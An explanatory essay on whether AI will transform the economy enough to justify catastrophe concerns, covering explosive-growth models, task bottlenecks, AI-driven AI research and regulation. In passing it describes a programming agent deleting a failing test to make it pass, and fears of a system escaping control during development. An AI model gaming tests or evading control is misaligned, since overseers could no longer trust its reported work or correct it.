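# Whether AI Will Be Transformative Enough to Justify Safety Concern, and Whether Regulation Will Suppress It First

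## The two questions and why they belong together

How much anyone should worry about advanced artificial intelligence depends largely on two forecasts: how far AI would change the world if people were free to build and use it, and whether governments will stop it before it changes very much. People who see little cause for worry often rely on one of the two. Some expect AI to add a little to economic growth and otherwise leave life roughly as it is. Others expect regulation to hold AI back as it did nuclear power, which safety rules made too expensive to build in the United States. People who do worry expect a large impact and doubt that law will prevent it.

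The two forecasts affect each other. Governments have little reason to stop AI if it looks harmless, and if they do stop it, there is little impact left to fear.

### What AI can do in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models write text and computer code, answer questions in most professional fields and find security flaws in software. They have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Many work as agents, meaning they take a goal, plan the steps and use software tools without a person directing each move. Agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do worse at messy work, where goals are vague and other people are involved. The podcast host Robert Wiblin surveyed experiments that try to measure this gap, including simulated vending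 machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counts the gap among the four biggest open questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less all the intellectual work that people do.

AI's abilities are impressive, but they have not yet made the economy unusual. In May, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American growth was average and unemployment was still under 5%.

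### Large impact, modest impact and catastrophe

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That could include changes in politics, war and daily life, which are hard to measure, so economists often use the narrower idea of explosive growth, meaning world output growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a war or a slump does not count.

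An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and is a third larger after ten. At 30%, it doubles in under three years and is almost fourteen times as large after ten. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose keynote talk is the subject of New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), expects a much smaller change. He thinks human bottlenecks will limit AI's effect to raising growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. Over thirty years, that extra half point would make the economy some 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but not one on the scale of an industrial revolution.

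The word "transformative" causes some confusion. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply it to electricity and the internet, both of which they call "normal" technologies. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative even if their growth forecasts differ tenfold.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer or user did not intend. It can be trivial, as when a programming agent told to make a failing test pass deletes the test. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Most misalignment is far less serious than that. Such a catastrophe could also happen without misalignment, since people could ask an obedient system to help them design a pathogen.

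For the two forecasts, safety concern means concern about catastrophe. This concern became a public cause in May 2023, when a group of AI technologists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Narayanan and Howard, 2023) questioned whether extinction deserved that priority.

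Ordinary harms are another matter, and they need no exotic future. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic, which was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis. It had done well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. A person can care a great deal about failures of this kind and think extinction far-fetched. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, takes roughly that position, as his title suggests. (Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.)

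### Delay, limits on uses, and suppression

When people predict that regulators will regulate AI "out of existence", they may have any of three outcomes in mind.

Delay means that law holds a technology back for a time and then lets it through, as when a new medicine spends years in trials before it reaches pharmacies. AI had a short delay in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, now fell under export controls. The controls covered everywhere outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and that the government had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*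 (2026) explains that the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees, so the only way to comply was to switch both models off for every customer. Customers could use Fable 5 again three weeks later, on 1 July, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. Anthropic had meanwhile promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, according to Fortune (2026).

Limits on particular uses forbid some uses of a technology or attach conditions to them, but leave the technology on the market. Adults may buy cars and alcohol, for example, but they may not drive drunk. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and to the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict requirements on uses it classes as high-risk. A European hospital may have to meet many conditions before using a model to help diagnose patients,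 and those conditions wouldn't apply to a student using a similar model to plan a holiday.

Suppression is much stronger, and means that law holds a technology far below the level people would otherwise build or use, for decades. Nuclear power in the United States is the usual example, and it shows why the definition cannot require the technology to vanish. In the comments under a post by the economist Robin Hanson, one reader objected to nuclear energy as the classic blocked technology because the country still had dozens of working reactors. The answer was that "the potential was vastly larger". The reader replied, fairly, that one could say the same of trains or antibiotics. A claim of suppression always depends on an estimate of what people would have built otherwise, which nobody has observed.

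Delay can also turn into suppression. In *This Time Is Always Different*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson claims that no committee with the power to hold back a big change until it seemed safe has gone on to allow it, and that such committees have typically blocked the change indefinitely. Drug approval looks like a counterexample, at least for single products. But his claim explains why some people hear "pause" and think of a permanent ban.

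### Four combinations

Together, the forecasts give four possible worlds. The table shows what each would mean for a funder, such as a foundation or government department, deciding how much to spend on AI safety.

| Impact AI would have if law left it alone | Does law suppress it? | What follows for spending on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Large | No | The case for spending against catastrophe is at its strongest, and the work is urgent. |
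| Large | Yes | The danger recedes for as long as the rules hold. Money should go to keeping them effective and to patient research in case they lapse. |
| Modest | No | Ordinary harms dominate. Testing products and compensating victims matter more than preparing for extinction. |
| Modest | Yes | There is little to guard against. The main loss is the benefit that people forgo, and the money would do more good elsewhere. |

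Delay and limits on uses both belong in the rows marked "No". A three-year delay postpones a model but does not prevent it. Someone can therefore predict a lot of AI regulation without predicting the kind that would make safety spending unnecessary.

Another difficulty is that limits on how AI is used can slow growth without addressing every danger. Erdil and Besiroglu mention laws that would bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a person supervises it, which they say would create an artificial bottleneck in the economy. Yet these laws would do nothing about a dangerous model inside the company that trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so for them rules on use address the risk directly. Such rules will be much less reassuring to people who fear that a system could escape control during development.

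The economic figures can also mislead because modest growth today does not show that catastrophe is remote. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, recalls a 2011 debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI catastrophe, pictured a small team in a basement building a program that could reprogram itself. In that scenario, AI has hardly any visible effect on the world until shortly before it takes over. Barnett thinks the scenario as Yudkowsky literally described it is now very unlikely because AI has developed so publicly. Still, "large impact" in the table has to include the power to do great damage as well as to raise output.

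### Two different reasons for calm

"It won't matter much" and "they'll ban it" can both sound reassuring, but they are different claims. The first is about technology and the economy, and if it is true, catastrophe is unlikely whatever governments do. The second is about politics, and it leaves open the possibility that AI would be extremely dangerous if governments left it alone.

Predictions of a ban also usually depend on other people being alarmed. Barnett expects rules to become stricter and broader along with "popular, growing fears about losing control of the technology". Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, observes that bans tend to fall on technologies that sound frightening, such as weapons of mass destruction and some medical research, and that effective bans come from a concerted effort. The political writer Richard Hanania, in *AI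 Doomerism as Science Fiction*, worries that people who expect catastrophe could scare enough politicians to delay a better future indefinitely. The three disagree about whether to welcome restraint driven by fear.

This makes it awkward to hold both reasons for calm at once. Anyone who expects AI to be a modest technology and also expects governments to suppress it has to explain why they would suppress a modest technology. The public may overrate the danger, or rules may accumulate for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as privacy, intellectual property and legal liability, which Erdil and Besiroglu list. But the forecast of suppression then needs its own evidence that the public will make this mistake or that these rules will add up to suppression.

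A person's view about AI's impact also doesn't settle their view about regulation. Wiblin gives the example of Dean Ball, a former White House staffer and co-author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within twenty years, and he regards the use of AI in bioweapon research as a real threat. But he is a prominent sceptic of AI regulation, partly because he thinks a democratic government should react to what people want instead of acting ahead of them.

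### The main camps

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, with people and organisations in control throughout.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think widespread automation and explosive growth are about as likely as not by the end of this century, and that regulation is unlikely to block that growth.

Neither of the two reassurances above describes Hanson's view. He expects AI to have a large effect, but he is calm about it because he doubts that great change has to end in disaster. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he attributed the fear of AI partly to a fear of change. He has since described future AIs as humanity's descendants, and said people should expect these descendants to differ from them and to win conflicts with them. According to *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and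 Analysis*, an opponent's account of a debate with him, he said that AGI could be a hundred years off, but also that the world economy could one day double every two months, which would multiply it 64-fold in a year.

Heninger thinks that regulation could plausibly stifle AI for a long time while the rest of society carries on much as before.

Barnett expects substantial safety regulation to come without any special push from people who worry about AI risk. He wants them to concentrate on making the rules good, and he warns against complacency. That he expects regulation doesn't mean he expects it to suppress AI. He has argued elsewhere that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. He, Erdil and Besiroglu replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) to critics who told them that their work would destroy the world.

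Yudkowsky is among those who expect catastrophe if people build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. Others take the danger very seriously without sharing his near-certainty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep such systems safe through control alone, without first giving them the right aims.

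## How automating labour could speed up economic growth

The strongest argument that AI will have a very large impact is that it could remove a limit every economy has had so far. A country can invest part of its output in more factories and computers, but it can't manufacture people. If AI systems could do people's work, the country could add workers through investment too, and each year's output would help pay for a larger workforce the next year.

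Growth once ran on a loop of this kind, in which more food supported more people, who grew more food and made more inventions. The loop stopped around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. In a 2021 report on explosive growth, Tom Davidson argued that AI could restart the loop if machines became good substitutes for workers. Hanson had modelled a similar change twenty years earlier. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, output in his model grew by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence and by around 40% a year after it, roughly the rate at which he thought computers were improving.

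### Why growth would accelerate

If a country doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), assuming the common weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour in production. If the number of workers doubles as well, output should double, because the country could build a copy of every workplace and staff it with equally good people. Economists call this the replication argument.

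Erdil and Besiroglu then let AI do all the work. AI workers become one more kind of capital, and the equation for output is short:

Y = A·K^β

Y is output and K is the stock of capital, including the computers that AI workers run on. A is total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, which economists use as a measure of technical progress. The exponent β sets how much output grows as capital grows. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output. If β is less than 1, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, perhaps because good land is running short.

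Technology improves too, because the economy spends some of its output on research. A second equation gives the speed of that improvement, where I is the amount spent on research:

(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

The exponent λ allows for crowding. When it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ captures how much more research each further 1% of progress takes as technology advances and ideas get harder to find. The long-run effect of more research depends on the ratio λ/φ, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 at about 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, ten times as much research eventually makes technology only about twice as productive.

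That sounds too weak to cause an explosion, but research only has to top up what the extra capital already provides. Take β = 1 and double everything that goes into production and research. The capital doubles output, and the research eventually adds another 25%, so output rises 2.5-fold. If people keep investing the same share of it, the next doubling of inputs comes sooner than the last, and growth speeds up. With β = 0.5 the same doubling of inputs raises output only 1.8-fold, and growth slows down. The dividing line is where output exactly doubles, so growth accelerates whenever

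λ/φ + β > 1

With λ/φ at 0.32, that means any β above 0.68.

The result therefore holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about β. The theory behind it also fits history fairly well. It explains why growth accelerated slowly over the many centuries when food supply limited population, and why it stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed. But people did the work in all of those economies, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they are applying their models outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Some economists also think that institutions such as property rights explain growth better than the number of workers and researchers does. Finally, the model assumes that AI does every task. If some essential tasks still needed people, the supply of human labour would again limit growth to some extent.

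### What an AI worker would have to cost

The condition gives the direction of growth but not its speed, so an economy could satisfy it and still take a very long time to reach growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the speed with a second calculation, which assumes that technology doesn't improve.

Here output depends separately on workers, human or artificial, and on other capital, with the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 used above. People save a share s of their income and spend it on building more AI workers, at c dollars each, and on more of everything else. If they divide the money well, the growth rate settles at a level proportional to s/c^0.7. Doubling the saving rate therefore doubles growth, and halving the cost of an AI worker raises it by about 60%. Fitted to the United States, with $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, the formula gives growth above 30% a year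 if

c < s^(10/7) × $150,000

The exponent 10/7 is simply 1 divided by labour's weight of 0.7. The table works out the threshold for four saving rates.

| Saving rate | Most an AI worker can cost if growth is to pass 30% a year |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5,600 |
| 20% | $15,000 |
| 30% | $27,000 |
| 40% | $41,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu put the actual cost at about $15,000. They used a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, and added $30,000 for three years of energy, so a dollar buys about 2 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. They based the computing a worker needs on an estimate of what the human brain does, 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Dividing the operations needed per year by the operations a dollar buys gives $15,000, which requires a saving rate of about 20%. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved far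 more.

The brain estimate is the least certain input. The report it comes from also gives a higher figure of 10^16 operations a second. That would raise the cost of an AI worker to $150,000, and the economy would have to save its entire income for growth to pass 30% a year. At a saving rate of 20%, growth would be about 6% a year before subtracting wear and tear, which is fast for a rich country but far from explosive. Even the lower figure assumes that AI software will be as efficient as the brain.

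Wear and tear also matters. The formula treats it as negligible, but the chips in the cost estimate last only three years. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that if capital lost 30% of its value each year, the required saving rate would double to about 40%.

AI workers would also need robot bodies for many jobs. An industrial robot for spot welding costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the saving rate would have to exceed 80%. Mass production might make robots much cheaper, but nobody knows by how much. The supply of chips is a further constraint. When Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, all the computing hardware in the world could have run at most perhaps 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American labour force. Their calculation leaves out the rise in chip prices that a rush to build more hardware would cause.

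Other omitted factors favour fast growth. By their figures, the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, so an AI worker would become roughly sixteen times cheaper in ten years. Companies could also copy their best AI worker as often as they liked, which they can't do with a human.

Current prices allow a crude check. According to OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at list prices. The agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about $420 for an agent's working day, or $105,000 for a year of 250 days, seven times the $15,000 in the calculation. The true figure could be well above or below this, because list prices include OpenAI's profit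 margin, the heaviest users spend ten times as much as the median, and eight hours of an agent's work may be worth more or less than eight hours of a person's. Still, the best AI labour seems to cost about as much as a professional's salary. If prices fell only as fast as hardware improves, they would take about seven years to reach $15,000.

Another objection is that all the additional output from AI workers would have to make existing people richer, which may be harder than providing the same goods to more people. When a human population doubles, output can double because there are twice as many people to feed and house, but AI workers don't need food or housing. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but answer that bringing everyone up to the living standards of their country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without any new inventions.

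### AI that does AI research

Better software could make AI workers cheaper without any new chips. If an AI worker needed a tenth of the computing, the formula above would give five times the growth at the same saving rate. How much growth speeds up therefore depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

Companies define the term differently. OpenAI uses it for any process by which AI speeds up the development of later systems, and in that sense it has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor entirely by itself, which Anthropic wrote had not happened and was not inevitable.

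*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback loop in which better AI adds to the number of researchers at work, and those researchers produce better AI. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Davidson, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, whereas such companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The loop can also run quickly, because a company can use improved software almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

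Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to measure how much of their research AI already does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy with no person in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI "collaborates" when it does large pieces of the work under close direction, and "leads", one level higher, when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

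Anthropic rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company admits the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-made work carries risks. The 26% figure also measures the share of work Claude leads, not how much faster research has become. If Anthropic gave Claude its most routine work first, research might have sped up much less than one would expect from that figure.

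OpenAI instead measured how often its agents completed research tasks on their own. In October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

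The company had explained its method in September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded at what a researcher asked, and the company sorted tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. The analysis covered only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. In the six months before that report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledged that the rise since March may partly reflect a change in what researchers choose to delegate.

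OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means the agents are worth about two extra colleagues for every three who stay. That is a large benefit, but far smaller than adding millions of researchers. The main ideas behind the company's latest models still came mostly from people, although Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes one researcher who credited the agent with key insights into GPT-6.2 Astra.

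All these figures describe the work that goes into research, not whether models are improving faster as a result. The best evidence on that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

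Outsiders can't check that last number. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also warned that the index it relied on favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

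OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of an Epoch AI index. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the field since late 2024. OpenAI and Epoch used different versions of the index and different starting dates, so part of the gap may be an artefact. Even so, OpenAI's figures are a reason not to treat Anthropic's doubling as the pace of the whole industry.

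Agents have done worst at research with no clear test of success. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data, and they finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But abandoning the best idea on the first day is a serious weakness in a researcher, and a benchmark with a quick, automatic score could easily fail to reveal it.

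### Whether computing power would stop the loop

A company can copy its AI researchers, but it has a limited number of chips to run them and test their ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates only if those extra researchers eventually more than double the software's efficiency again. In the growth model, this means λ/φ must exceed 1 without new capital, but the estimate for the American economy is only 0.32.

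However, AI research may be unusually productive. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the equivalent ratio in three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates come from limited data, and the ratio could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

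A shortage of computing power could still get in the way. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI, and it isn't obvious that more thinking can replace more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over those years, so the changes in each company's mix of computing and researchers should show how easily one replaces the other.

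Whether AI can keep accelerating AI research on fixed hardware depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. If it is above 1, clever planning can make up for scarce computing, and progress can keep accelerating if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, computing limits useful research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu think this scenario is fairly implausible.

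Their first estimate was 2.58, which would let the loop run. But useful experiments may have to get bigger as the best models do, so they then replaced a company's total computing power with the number of experiments it could run near the size of the largest models. With that one change, the estimate dropped to about zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

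Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Each comes from only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu based their figures for research computing on one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of large experiments almost by assumption, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also doubtful because taking account of model size changed it enormously, which should not have happened if total computing power were the right thing to count.

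How much a fixed stock of chips would limit AI research depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and AI might learn to do it better. If small experiments can replace large ones, researchers can learn much more from the same chips. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and say that only more data can resolve the question. They also list obstacles that more chips wouldn't remove. Training a leading model can take three months or more, for example, and in fields such as biology AI may have to learn from slow physical experiments.

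METR looked for such obstacles inside Anthropic and saw no sign that computing power, data or a shortage of new methods would seriously slow progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the review. A year without such obstacles also wouldn't show that the loop could sustain itself on fixed hardware, because Anthropic keeps adding chips.

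### The forecasters' odds

In a 2021 report, Davidson estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century, while Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at roughly even. The gap is larger than it looks because, as Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, Davidson's estimate assumed that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive, while theirs also accounts for the chance that it never does. If they put the chance of its arrival at 80%, for instance, their odds of explosive growth given such AI would be over 60%.

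Both forecasts are old for this field. Davidson wrote before ChatGPT existed, and Erdil and Besiroglu published in 2023. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI could then do only AI research tasks that take seconds. It now completes some that take experts days. This progress is a reason to raise the odds, but most of the new evidence concerns computer work done by people who build AI. Nobody has comparable figures for nursing or construction, which AI and robots would also have to take over before the increasing-returns model fully applied.

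## Why tasks that resist automation could keep the gains small

AI could do most of an economy's work and still raise output only modestly if the tasks left to people limited how much the automated tasks could add. A task that does this, and that nobody can automate cheaply, is called a bottleneck. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts to economists taking bottlenecks far more seriously.

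### The Baumol effect

Suppose a town has 100 workers, half making shirts and half cutting hair. Each worker produces one shirt or one haircut a day, and people want equal numbers of both, so the town produces 50 of each. A new machine then lets every shirtmaker produce ten times as much. The town now needs only nine shirtmakers, everyone else cuts hair, and people get about 90 shirts and 90 haircuts a day. If the machine could make shirts without any workers, everyone would cut hair and the town could produce 100 of each, so fully automating half the economy would only double output.

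Prices also change, because hairdressers' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Haircuts become expensive compared with shirts and take up nearly all of people's spending. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. As some industries become more productive, spending and jobs shift towards the industries that don't, and their slow progress increasingly determines how fast the whole economy grows.

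### How much the remaining tasks hold back

The town is an extreme case, because extra shirts can't make up for missing haircuts at all. Erdil and Besiroglu use a more general model, in which a number ρ (rho) describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When ρ is below zero, every task is essential, and the further below zero it is, the worse the bottlenecks are. Suppose AI makes all tasks practically free except for a fraction f, and the workers and equipment move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

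f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

If f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, the workers and equipment concentrate on the remaining tenth of the tasks. Each of those tasks gets ten times as much of both, which multiplies output by ten. The abundance of everything else multiplies it by ten again, for a 100-fold gain. With f = 0.5, each step doubles output, for a fourfold gain. A more negative ρ shrinks the benefit of abundance. With f still at 0.5, output rises 2.8-fold at ρ = −2, and as ρ falls further the gain approaches the doubling in the town example.

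Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. The table gives the total rise in output for three elasticities.

| Elasticity (ρ) | Half of tasks remain | A quarter remain | A tenth remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (−0.43) | 10-fold | 100-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 0.5 (−1) | 4-fold | 16-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.3 (−2.33) | 2.7-fold | 7-fold | 27-fold |

These are one-off gains, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A 27-fold rise would mean growth of 30% a year if it took twelve or thirteen years, but less than 7% a year if it took fifty. The formula also overstates AI's effect by assuming unlimited output on the automated tasks. If AI added only nine times the labour that people now put into each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even if AI could do every task.

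### Evidence on the two numbers

Nearly all of this dispute depends on the values of f and ρ. The evidence on ρ comes mainly from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a review that puts this elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3, the average in a different review. They argue that such studies overstate how easily one task can substitute for another. When wages rise, firms also automate new tasks, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

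A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheap. This is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but it is consistent with both 0.3 and 0.7. If a tenth of tasks remain unautomated, an elasticity of 0.3 would limit the gain to 27-fold, while 0.7 would allow a gain of more than 2,000-fold.

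The evidence on f is worse. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they have no good information about it. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building, but they don't know how much of it there is. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over. Its answers imply that the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, a period in which American growth did not accelerate. They call this measurement "heroic". With these figures, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If automation had gone half as fast, that minimum would drop to 0.1 points.

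Jones and Tonetti also work out what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at one part of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinite productivity there would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would add only 18% at an elasticity of 0.3. In this calculation, the displaced office workers stay idle. If they and their equipment could move freely to other tasks, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the gain would be about 78%. The actual gain would probably fall between 18% and 78%, because it takes time to retrain an accountant as an electrician.

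In their longer simulations, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. An investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation could come earlier than Jones assumes.

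Slow growth in the early years is compatible with either view. When tasks complement each other, automating the last few adds far more than automating the first few, because it removes the last bottlenecks. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, an economy that eventually automates everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never does. Average growth today is therefore weak evidence about how far automation will eventually go. The gains could also come too slowly to be explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a 10,000-fold rise in output would not be explosive if spread evenly over 80 years, though they think 30 to 40 years is about the longest that full automation would plausibly take once AI begins to affect growth.

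### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first released that year, he relied on a version of Hulten's theorem. According to this theorem, a cheaper way of doing a task raises productivity in the whole economy by roughly the task's share of the economy times the proportional saving. His calculation multiplies three numbers:

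productivity gain ≈ share of tasks AI could do × share of those that firms automate profitably × average cost saving

As Inc. Russia reports, Acemoglu estimated that AI could do simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of work in the American economy, and that within ten years firms would automate a quarter of these, or about 5% of all work. In his paper, he calculated that this would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. That implies an average cost saving of about 13% on the automated tasks (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.13 ≈ 0.0065). He thought even the 0.66% figure might be too high, since the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

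The result is very sensitive to the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different assumptions. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel got an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

Progress since 2024 has made the first of Acemoglu's inputs outdated, because he was thinking of simple office tasks and agents now handle much longer and harder work. The cost saving could also be much larger when an agent does the whole job, although the best agents still cost about as much as a professional. His assumption about adoption has held up better. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

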